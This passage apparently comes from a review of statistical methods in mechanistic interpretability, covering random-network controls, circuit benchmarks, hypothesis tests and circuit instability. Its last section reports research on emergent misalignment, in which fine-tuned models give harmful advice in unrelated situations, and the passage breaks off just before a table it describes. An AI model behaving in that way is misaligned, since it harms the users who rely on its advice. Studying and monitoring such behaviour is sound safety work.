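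| One re-initialised block | The rest of the trained network | Learning in that block matters |
| Rotated activity | Distances and angles between activity patterns | Particular neurons matter |
| Partly trained model | What the model had learned by then | Later training matters |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the text | Activity and labels are related |

A poorly chosen null gives misleading results. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the BERT probe, because activity in the random network really is related to sentiment. An ordinary linear probe works as well on rotated patterns as on the originals, so it would fail a rotation test even on a network that does compute sentiment. Rotation is useful only for testing claims about individual neurons.

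The test uses the p-value given earlier for comparison systems, called a Monte Carlo p-value. With *B* comparison networks, it is one plus the number of comparison networks that score at least as high as the real one, all divided by *B* + 1. For a probe, the score can be its accuracy. The added one counts the real network. Without it, a network that beat all of its comparison networks would get a p-value of zero, even if there were only three. If the real network were just another draw from the same family, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. Its chance of ranking in the top *k* would then be at most *k*/(*B* + 1), so the p-value is valid for any *B*. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 comparison networks.

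That minimum means that correcting for many separate tests requires many comparison systems, such as the 2,879 needed for 144 heads in the earlier example. A researcher who only wants to know whether the best result in a search is real can use far fewer by comparing only the highest score from each network. If the best head in the real network beats the best head in each of 19 random ones, the p-value is 0.05. It needs no further correction for the 144 heads, because each random network's highest score was also chosen from 144 heads.

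A 5% test against fully random weights still lets through up to one random network in 20, so the paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain after such a test is too strong. But the test takes little compute, since it needs no training and, for some of the nulls, each comparison takes at most one forward pass.

### What the probes found against random networks

The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, comparing each with probes on 100 random networks. The first probe again predicted sentiment, this time from trained BERT on 1,000 sentences. It beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it was not significantly better than the probes on random networks at any layer, although its advantage over them grew in the later layers.

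Single words often reveal a film reviewer's verdict, so a probe can probably do well even on random activity. That leaves trained BERT little room to do better, so this result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. A harder task, in which the answer depends on how words combine, would better test what the layers add.

The second probe predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the strategy of always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already present in the embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers.

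With 100 comparison networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which requires at least 239 comparison networks. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient and would keep three or more layers if each had that minimum p-value.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The comparison networks kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in every layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations, a large figure because results varied very little among the random networks. The trained layers add geographical information that a linear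 probe can use, but most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders can also produce apparent findings in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features, based on the text that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether the right words were marked in new examples. The score is the chance that the language model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

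In the smallest model, the trained version scored clearly higher than the random ones, but in the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that a word never had the same embedding twice. The control's scores were close to 0.5.

In the random networks, most features at every depth responded to one token or a handful of tokens, whereas in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as a feature for an abstract concept would. An explanation such as "the word *bank*" can be accurate and earn a high score even when the feature comes from a random network. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and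 measures of how abstract the features are.

The problem may be worse for language than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a meaningful word is already rare and distinct in text, so random layers can pass it along intact. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends instead on the relative positions of several pieces.

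Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third they let the directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. These constrained autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on standard measures:

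| Measure | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variation in activity reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The constrained autoencoders are only partly random, because the researchers trained their unconstrained parts. The third version also lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn a good deal. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the measures, which barely separate the two groups, than about whether trained autoencoders learn anything.

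In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activity by combining about 20 at a time, some much more often than others. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most frequent ones. Since each had as many features as there were true directions, most of its features probably matched no true direction. The fourth design recovered 43%. When every true feature was equally common, this design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only three of the 3,200. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well even when almost all of its features are wrong, but the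 percentages may not apply to real models because the artificial data follow a simple theory of how networks store features.

### Scoring searches against circuits found by hand

Random networks can reveal false positives, but only for claims that training should have made true. A researcher can't use them to measure what share of the components in a real circuit are false. That requires a correct circuit to compare with.

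Early studies used circuits that people had worked out by hand as the reference. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues scored three search methods against such circuits on five tasks, using ROC curves. Each method has a setting for how many connections it keeps. An ROC curve shows, for every setting, the share of the reference circuit's connections that the method found (the true positive rate) and the share of all other connections that it wrongly kept (the false positive rate). Their own method came first on three tasks, but its performance depended heavily on the choice of metric and corrupted prompts.

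Because so few connections belong to a circuit, a large share of a search's findings can be false even when its false positive rate is low. The indirect-object reference circuit contains 1,041 of about 32,000 connections. If a search finds half of those 1,041 with a false positive rate of 1%, 37% of its findings are false.

The published circuits used as references are also unreliable. Conmy and colleagues warn that they probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones, so some "false" findings may be correct. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* supported this warning in October 2026 with tests of published circuits run on their own on new prompts. The indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, but a circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time, and three of four automated search methods found circuits of the same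 size that did better on average.

Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on "reset" networks, which lacked the trained ability. All three methods found better circuits in the trained networks than in the reset ones. But with some settings, two of the methods also found fairly high-scoring circuits in the reset networks, which suggests those two are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

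Some researchers still treat a circuit found by hand as the correct answer. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which introduces a new search method, calls the indirect-object circuit a "ground-truth circuit" and reports what percentage of its components each method recovers. False findings do not lower this percentage, so a method that returned the entire network would score 100%.

### Compiled networks

Researchers can get a more reliable reference by writing the network's algorithm first. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. Since the compiler assigns each step to a particular head or MLP, the researcher knows the circuit without searching for it.

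Even in a network whose right answer is known, the correct set of connections depends on how the researcher tests them. On two compiled networks, the method of Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros, but did poorly when it used activity from another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains why. If a connection carries the same number on every prompt, setting it to zero can break the computation, but replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only when the test uses zeros. When the reference circuit and the search used the same kind of replacement, all three search methods tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

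A perfect score on a compiled network is weak evidence that a search method will work on a trained one. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the weights and activity in a compiled network are exactly zero, and that it never stores several features in the same neurons. A search that only has to separate zeros from everything else is much easier than a search of GPT-2.

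### Networks trained around a planted circuit

*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers that learned their weights by training but have a known circuit. For 85 of them, Gupta and colleagues started from a compiled network, assigned each part of its circuit to a part of a new transformer, and left the remaining heads unassigned. The training then rewarded three things:

- The new network gives the right output.
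- When the researchers swap the activity of an assigned part between two inputs, the output changes as it does in the compiled network.
- When they swap the activity of an unassigned part, the output stays the same.

The third requirement is new. Without it, a network could satisfy the other two while unassigned heads contributed to the output, leaving the planted circuit incomplete. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they met both swapping requirements on every validation input. The finished weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than compiled weights do. Setting unassigned parts to zero can still affect the output, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

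These networks make it possible to count errors. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran three search methods on the 16 main networks, which have 53 true connections between them. Two of the methods were attribution patching and a version of it that averages gradients at several points. The third, CircuitLasso, makes no interventions. It uses lasso regression to predict each component's activity from earlier ones, and keeps the connections with nonzero coefficients. Adding up the counts over all 16 networks, averaged over three runs, gives:

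| Method | True connections found | False connections | False share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 17.3 | 13.7 | 44% |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 26.7 | 8.7 | 25% |
| CircuitLasso | 22.7 | 7.0 | 24% |

All three methods missed more connections than they wrongly added, and even the best missed half. Yin and colleagues also report each method's average precision, but they score a network as zero when the method returns nothing, which understates the precision of cautious methods. Most of the false connections come from a few networks. One network with eight true connections accounts for five of CircuitLasso's seven false ones. The percentages are rough because there are so few connections. None of the methods had a target error rate.

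It's unclear how far these rates apply to real language models. Each *InterpBench* network is very small and performs a single task. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, notes that the tasks are fairly simple because people designed the circuits by hand, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite several researchers' concern that results on synthetic networks may not transfer. Gupta and colleagues argue that *InterpBench* is still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on these networks won't succeed on large ones. But plain attribution patching did badly in their own tests, and they suspect that training the networks to perfect scores had left gradients too small for it to use. A method that fails for that reason could still work on an ordinary model.

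According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. The study adds more networks with planted circuits so that a program can be trained on some and tested on others, but these networks are also synthetic.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Without a correct circuit to compare with, researchers usually choose between candidates by faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested whether this picks the better one, using ten *InterpBench* networks and four tasks on ordinary pretrained models. For every pair of equal-sized circuits, the study measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. It then counted a circuit as the better of the two if it more often gave the full model's answer on 100 other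 prompts. (For one task, completing a year, it counted correct answers instead.)

The first experiment involved no search. The researchers took a planted or published circuit and replaced some of its components, from a single one up to 75%, with others. The altered circuit sometimes scored higher than the original even though it matched the full model much less often. In one *InterpBench* network, when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the altered circuit scored higher than the planted one in 72% of comparisons. In those comparisons, it gave the full model's answer 61 percentage points less often than the planted circuit, on average.

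The second experiment compared circuits that automated searches had found. It produced the error rates of 13% to 24% mentioned earlier, which come from the four pretrained-model tasks, with activity from other prompts replacing the activity outside the circuit. Attribution patching with averaged gradients had the highest error rate, 24.4%. When the researchers used average activity as the replacement instead, its error rate was 46.2%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

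These percentages overstate the practical harm. The worse circuit matched the full model only 1.1 percentage points less often in the first case and 1.5 points in the second. With 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt, so luck may have decided which circuit counted as better in many of the pairs. The comparison between the two replacement methods is also uneven, because the test of which circuit was better always used activity from other prompts. This favours the faithfulness score that does the same.

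The study's explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit can score well because it works well on these unusual inputs, even if it is a worse account of what the model normally does. To check this, the researchers restored some of the outside activity to its normal values for 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets.

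They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some were likely to succeed by luck, and requiring a correction to work on a second set of prompts only partly guards against this. When they restored about 5% of the places where outside activity enters, they found a correction on the first set of prompts for 72 pairs, and it also worked on the second set for 60 of them. The explanation would also be less convincing if the same restorations often made correct rankings wrong.

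Because the study applied the same procedure to planted circuits and to pretrained models, it offers a rare direct comparison between them. Combining all four search methods, faithfulness preferred the worse circuit in the following share of pairs:

| Replacement for activity outside the circuit | Planted circuits | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from other prompts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activity | 12.0% | 27.6% |
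| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The tasks and candidate circuits also differ between the two columns, so the planting may not explain the whole gap. But the error was more common in the pretrained models under every kind of replacement. For the first two kinds, a researcher who relied on *InterpBench* alone would have expected the error about half as often as it occurred in the pretrained models.

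## Published circuits analysed again

Researchers can check a published circuit without knowing the correct circuit. They can test whether it has the properties a real mechanism should have, such as matching the full model's performance, and they can repeat the search to see whether it finds the same circuit again.

### Five hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first suite of hypothesis tests for circuits. The tests for equivalence, independence and minimality are strict, and check whether a circuit behaves as an ideal one would. The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity only compare the circuit with random ones.

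| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% | keep the null |
| Independence | After removal of the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Strength of the relationship between the two sets of scores | keep the null |
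| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one, over 90% of the time | Share of irrelevant connections that matter less | keep the null for every connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Share of random circuits it beats | reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | reject the null |

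Shi and colleagues tested independence with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships. They shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a stronger relationship than the real data.

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant connections. Shi and colleagues made them by adding a random input-to-output path to the circuit, which they assumed does nothing useful. They then removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit.

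The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, using a binomial test. A circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100 for the test to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models. Two of the four, the induction circuit (which continues a repeated sequence) and the docstring circuit (which completes Python documentation), come from very small transformers. The other two, for the indirect-object task and for completing a year, come from GPT-2 small.

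| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | conflicting reports |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits count as passing the equivalence test by design, because each performs exactly like its full network. The test can't be run on them, since neither the circuit nor the network ever outscores the other. The indirect-object circuit outscored its model on 24% of prompts, and the other three on 3% to 10%. The test counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails. The indirect-object circuit's failure is therefore consistent with the 87% of full performance that Wang and colleagues measured.

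The result of the independence test depends partly on the amount of data, as with any test against an effect of exactly zero. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.67, but its dataset has only 40 text sequences, so the test may have missed a weak relationship.

Shi and colleagues removed connections from each circuit one after another, starting with the least important, to see how much of the circuit was unnecessary. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little change in faithfulness. The docstring circuit is listed as a pass in the main results, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections mattered more than the irrelevant ones.

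The circuits did much better against random ones. The indirect-object and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat those containing 30%. A random circuit of that size usually lacks some of the published circuit's connections, so the result suggests that those connections matter. But the random circuits did not come from a search, so running the same search on a computational null would be a harder test.

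Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equal number of random connections from the rest of the model. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

Removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the whole model when the removed activity was replaced with activity from another prompt, but not when it was replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

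### What a pass means

A circuit passes the strict tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis, which can happen just because there are too few prompts. Suppose a circuit truly outscores the model on only 30% of prompts, well outside the allowed range. With 20 prompts, it would still pass the equivalence test about 89% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss such problems.

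A test that could establish equivalence would reverse the null hypothesis, as Kramár and colleagues did when they put an upper limit on missed components. The null hypothesis would be that the circuit's share of wins lies outside 40% to 60%. The researcher would need enough data to reject it.

Minimality requires a separate test for each connection, so Shi and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction across the connections within a circuit. The correction doesn't cover the search that found the circuit, which may have involved thousands of comparisons. It also makes the test easier for a circuit to pass, because it makes it harder to reject a connection as unnecessary. In a circuit with 1,000 connections, the test rejects a connection only if its p-value is at most 0.00005.

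### Repeating a search on new prompts

Shi and colleagues treated each circuit as fixed. Other researchers have repeated the search and measured how much the resulting circuits overlap. They usually use the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have a Jaccard index of 72/128, or 0.56.

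Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*) found the same average overlap when they resampled the prompts and reran the search. They used gradient-based searches on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models of about a billion parameters each, with 100 resamples per dataset.

This is partly because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an effect was often close to half its average, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the average. The search then uses these noisy scores to decide whether to keep each connection, so a small change in a score can add or remove one.

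The circuits overlapped more across newly generated datasets (0.79) and reworded prompts (0.80) than across resamples of the original prompts. It isn't clear why, since resampling is meant to imitate drawing new samples. The figure for rewording leaves out one of the three tasks.

Many of these circuits were poor explanations of the model. The circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time on average. In one Llama model, changing the gradient method on the indirect-object task produced a circuit that shared only one of 14 connections with the typical circuit, but both circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits like these doesn't show that good circuits are equally unstable.

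Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8.

### How much comes from the gradient estimates

Some of this variation is estimation error that a better method can reduce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied the version of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. It estimates a connection's effect as

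total change in activity × average gradient

This gives every gradient equal weight, even though the activity may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in activity during that step, then add up the results.

Suppose the activity rises by 0.8 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.2 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. The old method multiplies the total rise by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The new method multiplies the rise in each half by the gradient there, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, the actual change in output. When several branches add up to the output, the old method can rank them wrongly, but Wu and colleagues prove that their method always ranks them by the size of their true effects.

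They then ran both methods on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the new method's circuits overlapped more than the old method's, or about equally. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful, so the new method didn't gain stability by choosing irrelevant connections.

### Different wording, different circuits

Better estimates don't remove the differences between prompt templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for a single task, written in several templates. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and year tasks.

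These results look very different from the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after rewording. One possible reason is that they averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues argue that a task can appear in countless templates, so researchers may never find one circuit that covers it. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding such a circuit impossible, while the full text calls it potentially challenging. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because a task with countless templates may still use only a few circuits, and subject–verb agreement showed two main groups.

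They also tested models that other researchers had trained to use very few nonzero weights, hoping these would use the same circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore just have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

### Faithfulness depends on how researchers measure it

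A circuit's score can also change greatly while the circuit stays the same. Wu and colleagues measured faithfulness as the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, divided by the same change in the full model's output. The ideal value is 1, and the error is the distance from 1. If the full model's output changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 and the error is 20, although the two changes differ by 0.2.

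On one real subject–verb prompt, the error rose from 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections to about 80 for a larger one. Across prompts, the largest errors tended to occur where the full model's output barely changed, so Wu and colleagues consider most of these large errors harmless.

The choice of what replaces activity outside the circuit can matter even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the same connections to a small core circuit in Pythia-1.4B and measured the effect under three kinds of replacement. The connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points when the replacement was activity from another prompt, 14 points when it was average activity, and 0.4 points when it was zeros. Replacing activity with zeros disrupts the larger models so badly that almost no circuit can work. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the replacement method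 as well as the circuit, so scores from different replacement methods aren't comparable.

### One task analysed in thousands of ways

In August 2026, Mahale measured the combined effect of all these choices to find out whether two competent analysts, using the same software on the same model, would report the same conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and a provider could include a circuit in that documentation.

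Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main study, which covered the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The study combined options for seven choices: the search objective, the replacement activity, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the rule for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Every run with one of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

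A fixed program, not a language model, generated the short statement about each circuit's layers (early, middle or late) and spread, so that the wording would not add variation.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement (early layers, wide spread) came from 41% of the circuits, and the second most common (late layers, sparse circuit) came from 28%. If spread is ignored, 48% of the circuits pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones.

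The evaluation metric affected agreement more than any other single choice, but 59% of pairs still disagreed when it was fixed. The metric had almost no influence on circuit size. About 79% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale) came from the combination of replacement activity and corrupted prompts. A regulator who standardised the choice with the most influence on circuit size would therefore do little to make the statements agree.

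### Comparing circuits of the same size

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. The averages given earlier for circuits of equal size (27%, against 42% for random ones) combine very different cases:

| Connections in the circuit | Usable settings | Pairs that disagree, found circuits | Pairs that disagree, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
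| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 89% of the equal-sized pairs consist of two circuits with 10 connections or two with 10,000. The smallest circuits were correct only about half the time, so they barely perform the task. The largest contain almost a third of the model and always yielded the same statement. About half of the pairs with 1,000 connections per circuit, close to the size of the published one, yielded different statements.

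Random circuits of 1,000 connections always produced the same statement because each one touched all 156 heads and MLPs. This consistency is therefore not a sign of quality. The comparison with random circuits is informative only for the smaller sizes, where the search did better than chance.

### A rule for filing evidence

Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is stable enough to file with a regulator. The provider lists all the defensible settings, runs them, and finds the share that lead to the most common statement. The evidence passes at a tolerance *α* if

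share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − *α*

At the study's loosest tolerance, 20%, the share would have to be at least 80%, but it was 41%. Even the vaguest version, which had only two possible statements, fell short at 73%.

The rule measures agreement, so a statement can pass without being true. Random circuits with 1,000 connections would pass at any tolerance, because they all give the same statement. The result also depends on which settings the provider lists. Mahale asks for a citation for each setting, which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient settings but doesn't prevent it.

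The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the study was published. The usable circuits are an uneven sample, because the rule for circuit size discarded 78% of the settings for one metric and only 0.3% for another. As a result, a single metric produced 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% figure describes this mixture, and a more balanced set of circuits could give a different result.

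### Whether different circuits compute the same thing

Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the input while keeping the search settings fixed. For their copying task, they used words from four frequency bands and a mixture weighted by natural frequency. They ran three extractions for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

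In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for two circuits from different bands. This difference was statistically reliable, but most of the variation between circuits was present even within a single band.

The circuits performed almost identically, however. A circuit kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on prompts from another extraction in the same band. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of a full circuit's accuracy.

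To test for specialisation, the researchers started with the core of connections common to all five conditions and added those they considered specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding random connections raised it by one point. But the gains equal the full difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuits, so the test probably added every connection outside the core, including many shared with other bands. It therefore shows that the circuits transfer well, but not that the connections unique to one band do.

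A positive control makes the result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall an answer memorised in training, depending on the first token. Separate tests confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In these six, the circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

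Some results on the copying task don't fit perfect interchangeability. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from low-frequency words scored 92% on high-frequency words, but circuits from high-frequency words scored only 72% on low-frequency words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the low-frequency circuits being larger. Circuits also transferred well on a second task, subject–verb agreement, but the difference between the two directions was reversed in four of the five models. The tests can't detect specialisation at particular token positions.

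### Mahale's reply

Mahale argues that the circuits in that study don't behave alike. If different searches had found interchangeable versions of one mechanism, the disagreements Mahale reports would matter less. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but their accuracy alone would produce almost all of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

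That figure shows that the circuits make mistakes on different prompts, but not that they use different mechanisms. Many of them were too small to do the task, and circuits that answer at random agree only by chance. Even among accurate circuits, two damaged copies of the same mechanism could fail on different prompts.

Agreement on individual prompts isn't conclusive in the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. These circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The transfer tests and the positive control are much stronger evidence.

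The two studies are also compatible, because they vary different things. Changing word frequency under fixed settings can produce interchangeable circuits, even if changing the metric, the replacement activity and the circuit size can produce ones that are not. A researcher could compare the studies directly by running the same transfer tests on only those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well.

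### Why instability is not a false discovery rate

Overlap measures how much two searches agree, while the false discovery rate measures the share of reported connections whose null hypotheses are true. Either can be high or low regardless of the other, so an overlap of 4% doesn't mean that 96% of the connections are false discoveries.

Suppose a model has ten pairs of interchangeable connections and needs one from each pair. If a search keeps one from each pair at random, two runs will share about five of the 15 connections they find between them, an overlap of 0.33. Every connection can do the job, so the false discovery rate is zero if the null hypothesis is that a connection can't do it.

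Low power can have the same effect. If 1,000 connections matter and each search finds a random 200 of them, two searches will share about 40. Their overlap is 40/360, or 0.11, again with no false discoveries. Conversely, a search can be perfectly stable and always wrong, for example if every dataset contains the same shortcut.

Researchers call the problem of interchangeable parts non-identifiability. The small "exclusive or" network with 85 perfect circuits is one example. Méloux and colleagues also found 25 ways to interpret those circuits as logic gates that exactly matched the neurons' activity. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, all with perfect scores.

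Correcting for multiple tests cannot remove this ambiguity. It makes it harder for a component to pass by luck, but interchangeable components pass because they can do the job. A stricter threshold would keep all of them or reject all of them. Adding prompts reduces only the instability that comes from sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction and caution that unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability, because noise alone could have produced them.

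Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. Requiring a connection to appear every time can remove parts that the circuit needs. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the example with ten pairs, no connection would appear in every extraction if there were enough of them, even though the model needs one connection from each pair. A researcher could instead report each pair as a group, as geneticists do with near-duplicate variants.

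## What published safety studies report about their errors

Most of the circuits discussed so far perform harmless tasks, such as choosing between two names. Safety researchers use the same methods to look for the components behind harmful behaviour. If they identify the wrong components, a developer could edit the wrong part of a model or monitor the wrong signal. The studies below are examples rather than a full survey.

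### A search for the heads behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow kind of harmful example starts to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times, once each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

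They had 69 prompts, each paired with one harmless and one harmful response, and divided them into three sets:

| Step | Prompts | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a layer | 10 validation | 36 layers | layer 23 |
| Rank the heads before that layer | 50 discovery | 368 heads in each model | top five in each model |
| Measure the effect on behaviour | 9 test | the five heads together, and ten random sets | change in the rate of harmful answers |

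For each layer, Haseeb and Tahir used the discovery prompts to find a "misalignment direction", the average difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless responses. They then used the validation prompts to measure how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activity along that direction. Layer 23 showed the largest shift in the medical and finance models. In the sports model, the shift was slightly larger at layer 35 (0.0732) than at layer 23 (0.0731), but they used layer 23 for all three models.

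Each of the 23 layers before layer 23 contains 16 attention heads. The researchers patched each head's fine-tuned output into the original model, measured how far this moved the activity at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction, and kept the five heads with the largest effects.

For the final test, they replaced the output of all five heads with the original model's output while the fine-tuned model wrote 16 answers to each test prompt. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful and coherent. They repeated this with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads per layer as the selected set. The last column of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

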